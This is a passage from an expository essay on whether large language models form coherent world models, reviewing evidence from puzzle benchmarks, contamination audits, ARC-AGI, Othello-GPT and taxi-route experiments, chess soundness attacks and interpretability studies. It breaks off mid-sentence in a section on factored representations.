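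A collapse at that size could reflect a steady rate of occasional errors rather than a sudden loss of ability, because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the 255 moves needed for 8 disks without an error in only 8% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds 77% of the time with 8 disks and 36% with 10.

The Apple researchers tested a version of this explanation. LLMs normally choose each token partly at random, and over hundreds of moves an unlucky choice becomes probable. DeepSeek-R1 failed at 8 disks with the randomness turned off, whereas with it on, the model solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9. Random choice therefore did not cause the failure, though a model that always picks its most probable token can still lose track of a disk.

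The researchers' evidence from shorter puzzles is more convincing. Models also collapsed on Checker Jumping at a size that needs 24 moves, and on River Crossing with three pairs of people, which needs 11. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve these 79% and 90% of the time, respectively. The *Comment* notes that a puzzle's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule, while other puzzles require searching through possible moves. This difference explains why a model might manage 100 moves of one puzzle and fail at 11 of another, but it also implies that the models were bad at search.

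The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, so models should not have lost marks for failing to solve them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that models could solve some of the solvable versions with more than 100 pairs. It also found that models still had trouble with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could work in stages. The impossible puzzles don't explain the failure with three pairs of the River Crossing either, because that puzzle has a solution.

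The *Comment* also reports a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded in writing a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows little more than that they could state the method in code. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could have memorised the program, and the same program works for 3 disks or 15.

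*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of what goes wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without reasoning, had to move 7 disks, which takes 127 moves. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued until move 63, when it reported that every disk had arrived. Six disks take 63 moves, so the model may have been following the pattern of the smaller puzzle. It had lost track of the disks and did not correct the error. The larger reasoning models probably failed at eight or nine disks for a similar reason. They had the right method but could not keep an accurate record of the disks' positions while applying it. Most people would also want real disks or paper to keep track of the 255 moves that eight disks require.

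### Looking for test questions in the training data

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they look for contamination indirectly. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied several methods to MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results along with the correct answer.

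This flagged 13.8% of the questions. A search engine can't show which pages a developer used for training. Each subject also had only nine questions, so the most striking figure, 66.7% for philosophy, represents six questions. The audit also estimates that contamination adds 5.4 percentage points to scores in science and mathematics, but this is more an assumption than a measurement, because it is the models' accuracy multiplied by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

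Reddy M and Karmakar then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the new wording described things indirectly instead of naming them. However, the audit's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66% on the original questions, which would make the drop for indirect wording 11.5 points instead of 7. Results vary a lot between models. GPT-4o scored almost nine points higher on its own paraphrases, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-235B scored more than 13 points lower. With 100 questions, chance alone can easily move one model's score by five points.

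The last method tests recall. The researchers hid one of the wrong answer options, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. In a separate test, they hid a word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model produced at least half of the words in the hidden option or the exact word missing from the question. On average, 72.5% of questions met this criterion.

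Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with the near-zero success of random guessing, but LLMs learn to predict words from context throughout pretraining. Almost anyone could fill the gap in "the French ___ of 1789". If three of the options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is easy to guess. A fair baseline would use questions written after the models were trained, and the audit includes no such questions.

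The rewording results are also evidence against the 72.5% figure. If the models had memorised the answers to 72.5% of the questions and could solve 54.5% of unfamiliar ones, the formula above predicts a drop of 33 points. If they had memorised 13.8%, it predicts a drop of 6 points, close to the 7 in the audit. This check is rough, since models may recognise a reworded question, but it makes the 13.8% figure more plausible.

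DeepSeek-R1 produced at least half of the words in the hidden option 76.6% of the time, more often than any other model, but it never reproduced an option or filled in the hidden word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar infer that R1 had stored the questions in a "distributed" form that kept their meaning but not their wording. They think this also explains why R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right in the rewording test.

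It is much more likely that the researchers' software misread R1's answers. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, filled in 60% of the hidden words exactly. R1 would have to be very bad at ordinary English to get none of 513 right. If the software had compared the missing text with R1's reasoning as well as its answer, the long output would often have contained half of the right words but never matched exactly. The same fault could also have pushed R1's multiple-choice accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek reported about 91% for R1 on MMLU. Besides, a model that remembered what the questions were about should do better on them than other models, not worse.

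### ARC-AGI, a test built from new puzzles

A test can also use new problems instead of altering old ones. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs a particular task. Its puzzles use coloured grids, as ConceptARC's do, and require very little knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format.

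ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median number of actions among people who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public. People solved every game, but a typical person would score below 100%, because half of those who finish a level need more actions than the median and others don't finish.

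For the older versions, LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that people solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that people averaged about 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The models' scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is approximate. The current figures are from ARC Prize's leaderboard, except the 81.2%, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

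| Version | People | An earlier model score | Best model score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 64% on average | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 60% on average | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | baseline set at 100% | 0.51% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 100% with the developer's memory features (GPT-6.2 Astra); 81.2% without them (Claude Fable 5.2) |

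For years, ARC-AGI-1 was the sceptics' best evidence. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), noted that models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. OpenAI's o3, trained on the public practice puzzles, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

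Some of those low scores reflected the test set-up. ARC Prize's standard software, or harness, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also look shallow, and the commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point about forgotten debates.

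When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 99.9% with these memory features and 62.7% without them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI's use of the higher figure. The objection is reasonable for comparisons with older scores, but the lower figure is also impressive. On the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months, so most of that improvement can't have come from the memory features.

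The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* raises a different objection, that labs now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also acknowledges that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles used to score commercial models could leak, because testing sends them to the companies' servers. The prize competition avoids this risk by running entries offline on private puzzles. Faisal reports that the competition's winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, so leaked answers can't explain most of the progress.

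Practice on similar puzzles might explain more of it. A specialised model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier, so a good score evidently doesn't require broad understanding. The method surrounding the model matters too. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reports scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on modest hardware. On ARC-AGI-3, the system tested its guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and saved the confirmed and rejected rules in files. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. The people who designed these procedures deserve some of the credit for joining the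 pieces.

GPT-6 Astra did much of this without being told to. In the standard harness, where it had to choose what to note, it invented a compact notation for the objects in a game, their positions and what each control did. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. Wentworth thought LLMs don't assemble the pieces into one picture and notice when they don't fit, but Astra's behavior here is very close to that. However, each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and Astra built its picture from scratch while playing, without having to reconcile it with the far larger and messier body of knowledge it had acquired in pretraining.

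## Models trained on small worlds with known rules

To tell whether a model has a coherent picture of something, researchers need the true picture to compare it with. Nobody can write down all the rules behind the text of the internet, so some researchers train small networks from scratch on board games, street directions or simulated planets, where they know every rule. The network sees only sequences, such as lists of moves, and learns to predict what comes next, as an LLM does in pretraining. The researchers then check whether the network has built a world model or has instead picked up regularities that usually give the right answer. A world model is an internal representation of the domain's states and rules that the network uses to make predictions.

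### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

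Othello allows far too many games for a network to memorise. As a further check, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal values, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

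A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the internal values until the probe's output showed one disc in a different state, then let the network finish its prediction. The predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, which makes it hard to argue that the network was recalling positions from its training games.

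These probes had to be fairly complicated, because simpler ones, which only take a weighted sum of the internal values, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had failed because of their labels. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, simple probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's internal representation of the board.

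Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it completed its internal board. It can't have derived those moves from the completed board. Editing the internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use several methods at once.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats such experiments as evidence that language models learn a system's rules instead of merely memorising patterns. This doesn't explain how the network works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, found that it uses many separate rules, each limited to a few squares. One rule is that if a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong,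 and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only these rules and no compact procedure. If so, something like Freeborn's fractured understanding can be enough for a network to play legal moves almost every time.

Some commenters on the report doubted that a network that uses many local rules has no algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated checks if a computer ran them all in parallel. Another noted that updating the board one move at a time can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. These are good objections, because a network like this may have no tidier solution.

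Networks can also learn more than local rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports that the chess engine Leela internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. However, Leela is trained to win, which rewards looking ahead more directly than training to predict random moves does.

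### Testing a model's map with street turns

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

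Their tests are for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The tests rely on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about such systems. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, and any two different states must differ in at least one continuation they allow.

Suppose a taxi is driving through a simple grid of streets. "East, North" and "North, East" lead to the same corner, so a model with a correct map should allow the same further turns after both. If it allows "North, West" after one route but rejects it after the other, it has treated one corner as two places. The researchers call this a compression error.

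"East, East" leads to a different corner, one block further east. The next turn can't distinguish the two, because both allow a driver to go north or east. But from the first corner the driver can go east twice, while from the second this would end in the river. A model that allows "East, East" from both has merged two places into one. This is a distinction error, and the corresponding score is:

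recall = distinguishing sequences the model recognises / all true distinguishing sequences

To recognise a distinguishing sequence, the model must allow it from the corner where it is possible and reject it from the other corner. The researchers count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. They also measure distinction precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real. To test compression, they generate 30 continuations after one history and check whether the model allows every turn in them after the other history.

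### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them. The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths with randomly varied street lengths to imitate traffic, or as random walks.

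Nearly 100% of the next turns chosen by all three models were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. To test how the models handled detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid trips, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
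|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drop in completed trips from 99% to 69% implies that a single detour ruined almost every trip that had one, whereas a person who knew the city would have found another route. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so if the researchers replace 1% of turns, about 68% of trips have no detour, and the model completed about that many.

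The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets facing impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

However, that model's map was good enough for most driving, although it was wrong in places. Its routes were almost perfect even when the researchers replaced half its turns. Its compression score of 0.50 also reflects strict scoring, since a pair of histories scores zero if the model is inconsistent on just one of 30 continuations. If each continuation has 40 turns and inconsistencies fall at random, a model that is inconsistent on only six turns in 10,000 would score about 0.49. When the researchers checked only the next turn,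 the model that had scored 0.50 scored 100%.

The tests also penalise models for learning their training data well. A model trained only on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal but wasteful turn. When routes depend on traffic, earlier turns also reveal which streets are slow, so an ideal predictor shouldn't treat two histories alike just because they end at the same corner. These effects explain some of the low scores but not the failures after detours.

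The training data mattered just as much in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves. Random games include positions that good players avoid, which probably teaches the rules better. But there were also nearly 180 times as many random games, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

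Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain why ordinary training can fail to merge histories that lead to the same state. The transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, can use every earlier token when making a prediction, so it does not need to keep a compact summary such as the current street corner. They added a training objective that rewards such a summary by making the network predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token, and they report more compact representations and better planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the Manhattan routes when the model learns to predict several tokens at once. These results suggest that poor compression comes partly from the training objective and that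 developers can reduce it.

### Orbits without gravity

A world model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a trained model assumes when a few examples leave the answer open. They call the method an inductive bias probe, and it is easiest to follow in a world that consists of five positions on a line:

1. Train a model to predict sequences of steps left, steps right and pauses.
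2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Ask it to label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

If the model tracks positions, it should always give the same label to two sequences that end at the same position, and often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second. Older recurrent networks, which unlike transformers keep a running summary, did better, and the best scored 0.78 and 0.92.

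In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained network fine-tuned on the same labels scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on 20 million games did not make the model more inclined to generalise by board position. The transformer tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because it only had to predict those moves.

But the same model did much better than an untrained one on questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. Pretraining had taught it something useful about the board, even if its predictions from very few examples didn't consistently follow the board.

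The best-known experiment concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with great accuracy, even 100 steps ahead. The aim was to see whether it had gone beyond Kepler's ellipses and found Newton's law of force:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then used a program that searches for a formula matching its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance. With a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

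That comparison is slightly unfair. The force on a small planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path barely does, so no model could work out the mass from the orbit. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the transformer two true forces from each orbit they tested. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, again without success. In their test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the model's predictions were still poor. The missing masses therefore can't explain the whole failure.

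Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the data was given to the model. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more similar than those of distant ones. The model had to learn that position 3,001 lies next to position 3,002, and it learned this only roughly. It could hardly discover a law that depends on distance without representing distance accurately.

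Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. When the model received 100 past positions, the size and shape of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from its internal values. When it received only two, the gravitational force could be read almost perfectly instead.

The Kepler result is more impressive because an ellipse is a single rule that covers a whole orbit, and the researchers didn't direct the model to find one. Their choices contributed more to the Newton result. A model has to work out the acceleration to get from two positions to the next, so restricting it to two positions comes close to specifying the computation. Every orbit in this version also had the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Transformers can evidently represent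 both laws, but what they learn depends on choices that have little to do with the amount of data. The model given more past positions also made better predictions, so training on prediction alone would have favoured the Kepler solution.

### Chess games that break the rules

A model can appear to always follow the rules because nobody has tried the sequences that expose its mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such sequences in chess. They call a model sound if it never answers a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move. Their attacking program plays White and makes only legal moves. In the strongest attack, it picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

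They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each, combining six sets of games with four training objectives. By the usual measure, the share of moves that are legal, the models trained on the largest sets scored 99.75 to 99.98%, but none of the 24 was sound. The attack forced an illegal move from a model trained on 10 million random games in 97% of attempts, each starting from an opening in the model's own training data.

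As in the Tower of Hanoi, one mistake anywhere counts as failure. A model that makes legal moves 99.75% of the time would make at least one illegal move in 17% of games where it makes 75 moves. The attack is also far harsher than normal play, because the attacker can see the model's probabilities. And the model receives only a list of moves, as in blindfold chess, where most people would lose track of the pieces. The 97% figure shows that gaps are easy to find with the right tools, not that the model usually breaks the rules.

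Models trained on more data made illegal moves in fewer games. With ordinary next-token training, a model trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of its games against an opponent making random moves, while one trained on 10 million did so in 67%. Models trained on large sets of real or computer-played games seemed sounder still. The strongest attack succeeded only about 39% of the time against a model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess.

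Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model was good at steering games back towards familiar positions, so they started from openings of random legal moves that weren't in the training data. The attack's success rate rose to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. This supports their suspicion, though 86% is still lower than the 97% for the model trained on random games. Together with the Othello results, this comparison suggests that random data is not always better, and that the amount and variety of data both matter.

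Changing the training objective had a mixed effect. One alternative taught the model to spread its probability over all legal moves instead of predicting the one that a player made. This should have helped, because ordinary training on good games does little to teach a model the difference between an illegal move and a bad one. It made some models trained on random games more robust, but many broke down once a game went past 150 moves, the longest in the training data. The rules of chess don't depend on the length of the game, so what those models learned must have depended on it. Because of these late failures, the attacks usually succeeded more often in the end than against models with ordinary training.

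Training the models to report the board position as well hardly made them less prone to illegal moves. When an attack designed to confuse the board probe produced an illegal move, the position the probe read from the model usually showed that the move was illegal, and it did so at least 80% of the time in the models trained on the largest sets. As with GPT-4o's failed rhyme, the model had the relevant information but did not use it.

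Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the internal representation of the board has little causal role in most of their chess models, which seems to conflict with the Othello edits. But they read the board from the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its move, while the Othello researchers also edited earlier layers. A chess model might use its board representation in the middle layers and still show little connection between board and move in the last one.

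### What carries over to frontier models

Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but the taxi models predicted almost perfectly without forming a coherent one. Small models are enough to establish that both outcomes are possible. It is much harder to infer how often each occurs in a frontier model.

There are good reasons to expect frontier models to do better. They are trained on rulebooks, street maps and physics textbooks as well as examples of moves and routes. They also have far more to learn relative to their size. According to the interim report on Othello-GPT, the model's 25 million parameters may be far too many for such a simple game. This gives it room to store thousands of separate rules, whereas a network with less spare capacity might have to find shared ones. Reasoning models can also write down the position, check it and correct their mistakes,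 while a small model has to produce each move immediately.

Internet text, however, resembles championship games and sensible taxi routes more than random walks, because people mostly write about things that make sense and happen often. No training set will cover the real world as thoroughly as 20 million random games cover Othello. A frontier model may therefore handle unfamiliar situations worse than its scores on familiar tasks suggest, like a taxi driver who can't cope with a detour.

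Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on eight full-size LLMs, including GPT-4, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 0.21. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

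A model failed this test if its judgments disagreed on any one of five further statements. If mistakes are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 84% of the time would score about 0.21. So GPT-4 may have had a fairly accurate picture of the seating but often made mistakes in applying it. The result is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

The other test used reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Vafa and colleagues gave them 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions, and asked them to predict it at the rest. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. In the published example, each given outcome times the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212, so anyone who tried an inverse-square law could have filled in all the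 missing values.

These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have failed at using a concept they could define. Having to write out hundreds of small numbers by hand must also have made the task harder. The test used only five solar systems per model, which is too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. A model that can run code could check an inverse-square guess against the ten known values in a few lines. GPT-6 Astra checked its guesses about ARC-AGI-3 games in much the same way, so today's models would probably do better on this test if they could run code.

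## What has been found inside the networks

A model that gets every sum right may have one procedure for adding, or fifty that each cover some of the cases. Its answers would be the same either way, so no exam could reveal which it has. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying a network's internal computations. Their work is the most direct evidence on whether LLMs' knowledge is fragmented, though many of the clearest results come from networks far smaller than an LLM.

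### How researchers read a network

A neuron in a network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a single number, its activation. Researchers can record every activation for any input and change any of them to see how the output changes, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean.

Researchers who looked for the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly found early on that some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons in overlapping combinations. Many researchers therefore turned from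 single neurons to features, patterns of activation across many neurons that each stand for one thing. They often find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a few patterns at a time.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was in the input. To test whether the model used the feature, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to say that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes, just as editing Othello-GPT's internal board showed that the board affected its moves.

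Researchers can also copy activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another, a technique called activation patching. If copying a few activations from a sentence about Italy into a sentence about France changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those activations probably represent the country. By repeating such tests, researchers can sometimes trace a circuit, the connected parts that carry out one computation. They can then use the circuit to check whether the network adds pencils the same way it adds chickens.

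### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that a network can perform well and still be badly organised internally. According to their fractured entangled representation (FER) hypothesis, conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. It also tends to entangle things that should be independent, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which contains each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. Kumar and colleagues compare FER to a program with slightly different copies of the same calculation in many files.

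Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and returns a colour. Repeating this for every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers can also draw each neuron's activation at every pixel as a separate picture. Nobody can show an LLM's behaviour this completely, because it has far too many possible inputs.

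Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons. Visitors had no target and chose whatever looked interesting. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

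Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the method of small weight adjustments that developers also use in pretraining. The two skulls look the same, but the networks' neurons are very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry seems to be absent until the final output. The 12 layers before it contain irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

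Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. One weight in the Picbreeder network controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight bent the skull out of shape and usually destroyed its symmetry. The copy's features might have been well organized but spread across many neurons, so the researchers also changed many weights at once in random directions. Again, only the Picbreeder skull varied in sensible ways.

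The two networks give practically the same output for every input, so the difference between them has no effect until something changes the networks. Kumar and colleagues think it matters most for learning and creativity. If a network has one set of arithmetic rules for calculus and another for physics, learning a better way to multiply in calculus won't improve its physics.

The comparison may exaggerate the problem. The copy had a single picture to reproduce, and its training data included every pixel, so learning that the halves matched would not have helped it. In LLM training data, the same regularity appears in countless different texts. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on many skulls would learn symmetry, but leave the question for future work. Picbreeder's networks also had an advantage in the weight test. Each generation consisted of randomly altered networks, and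 visitors kept those whose images still looked good, which in effect selected for networks that respond well to changes in their weights. Gradient descent did not select for this.

Kumar and colleagues put more emphasis on the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later versions built on it. An earlier experiment supports the idea that the lack of a target matters. When researchers used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a chosen picture, without people guiding the search, the algorithm produced larger and more cluttered networks than the originals. LLMs have a target, and they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before learning arithmetic properly.

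### From the skull to language models

LLMs may have the same problem, but this is a hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues looked inside the picture networks, but their own evidence about LLMs comes from the models' answers. In all three attempts, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things, but it also counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals in all three attempts. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

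The counting example is good evidence that GPT-3 did not add in the same way every time. The other examples are weaker evidence. The two tasks are not really identical, because replacing one word in a sentence can make the next word ungrammatical. When GPT-4o replaced "I" with "you" or "we", it also changed "am" to "are". The image generator may simply have had far fewer pictures of apes' hands to learn from.

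GPT-4 counts the chickens correctly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single procedure for counting, or may only have enough separate ones to cover the common cases. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute from behaviour, because inconsistent answers support it and consistent answers are still compatible with it. Evidence from inside the networks is a better test, and much of the evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the models.

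### Evidence that transformers keep separate things apart

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data generated by five random processes running in parallel. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 possible tokens. Each token was a single number, like a code for the combined result of five dice, with nothing in it to show that it combined five outputs.

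To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state of each process. Each estimate takes two numbers. The model could keep five separate estimates or a single estimate for every combination of states, and the two options need very different amounts of space:

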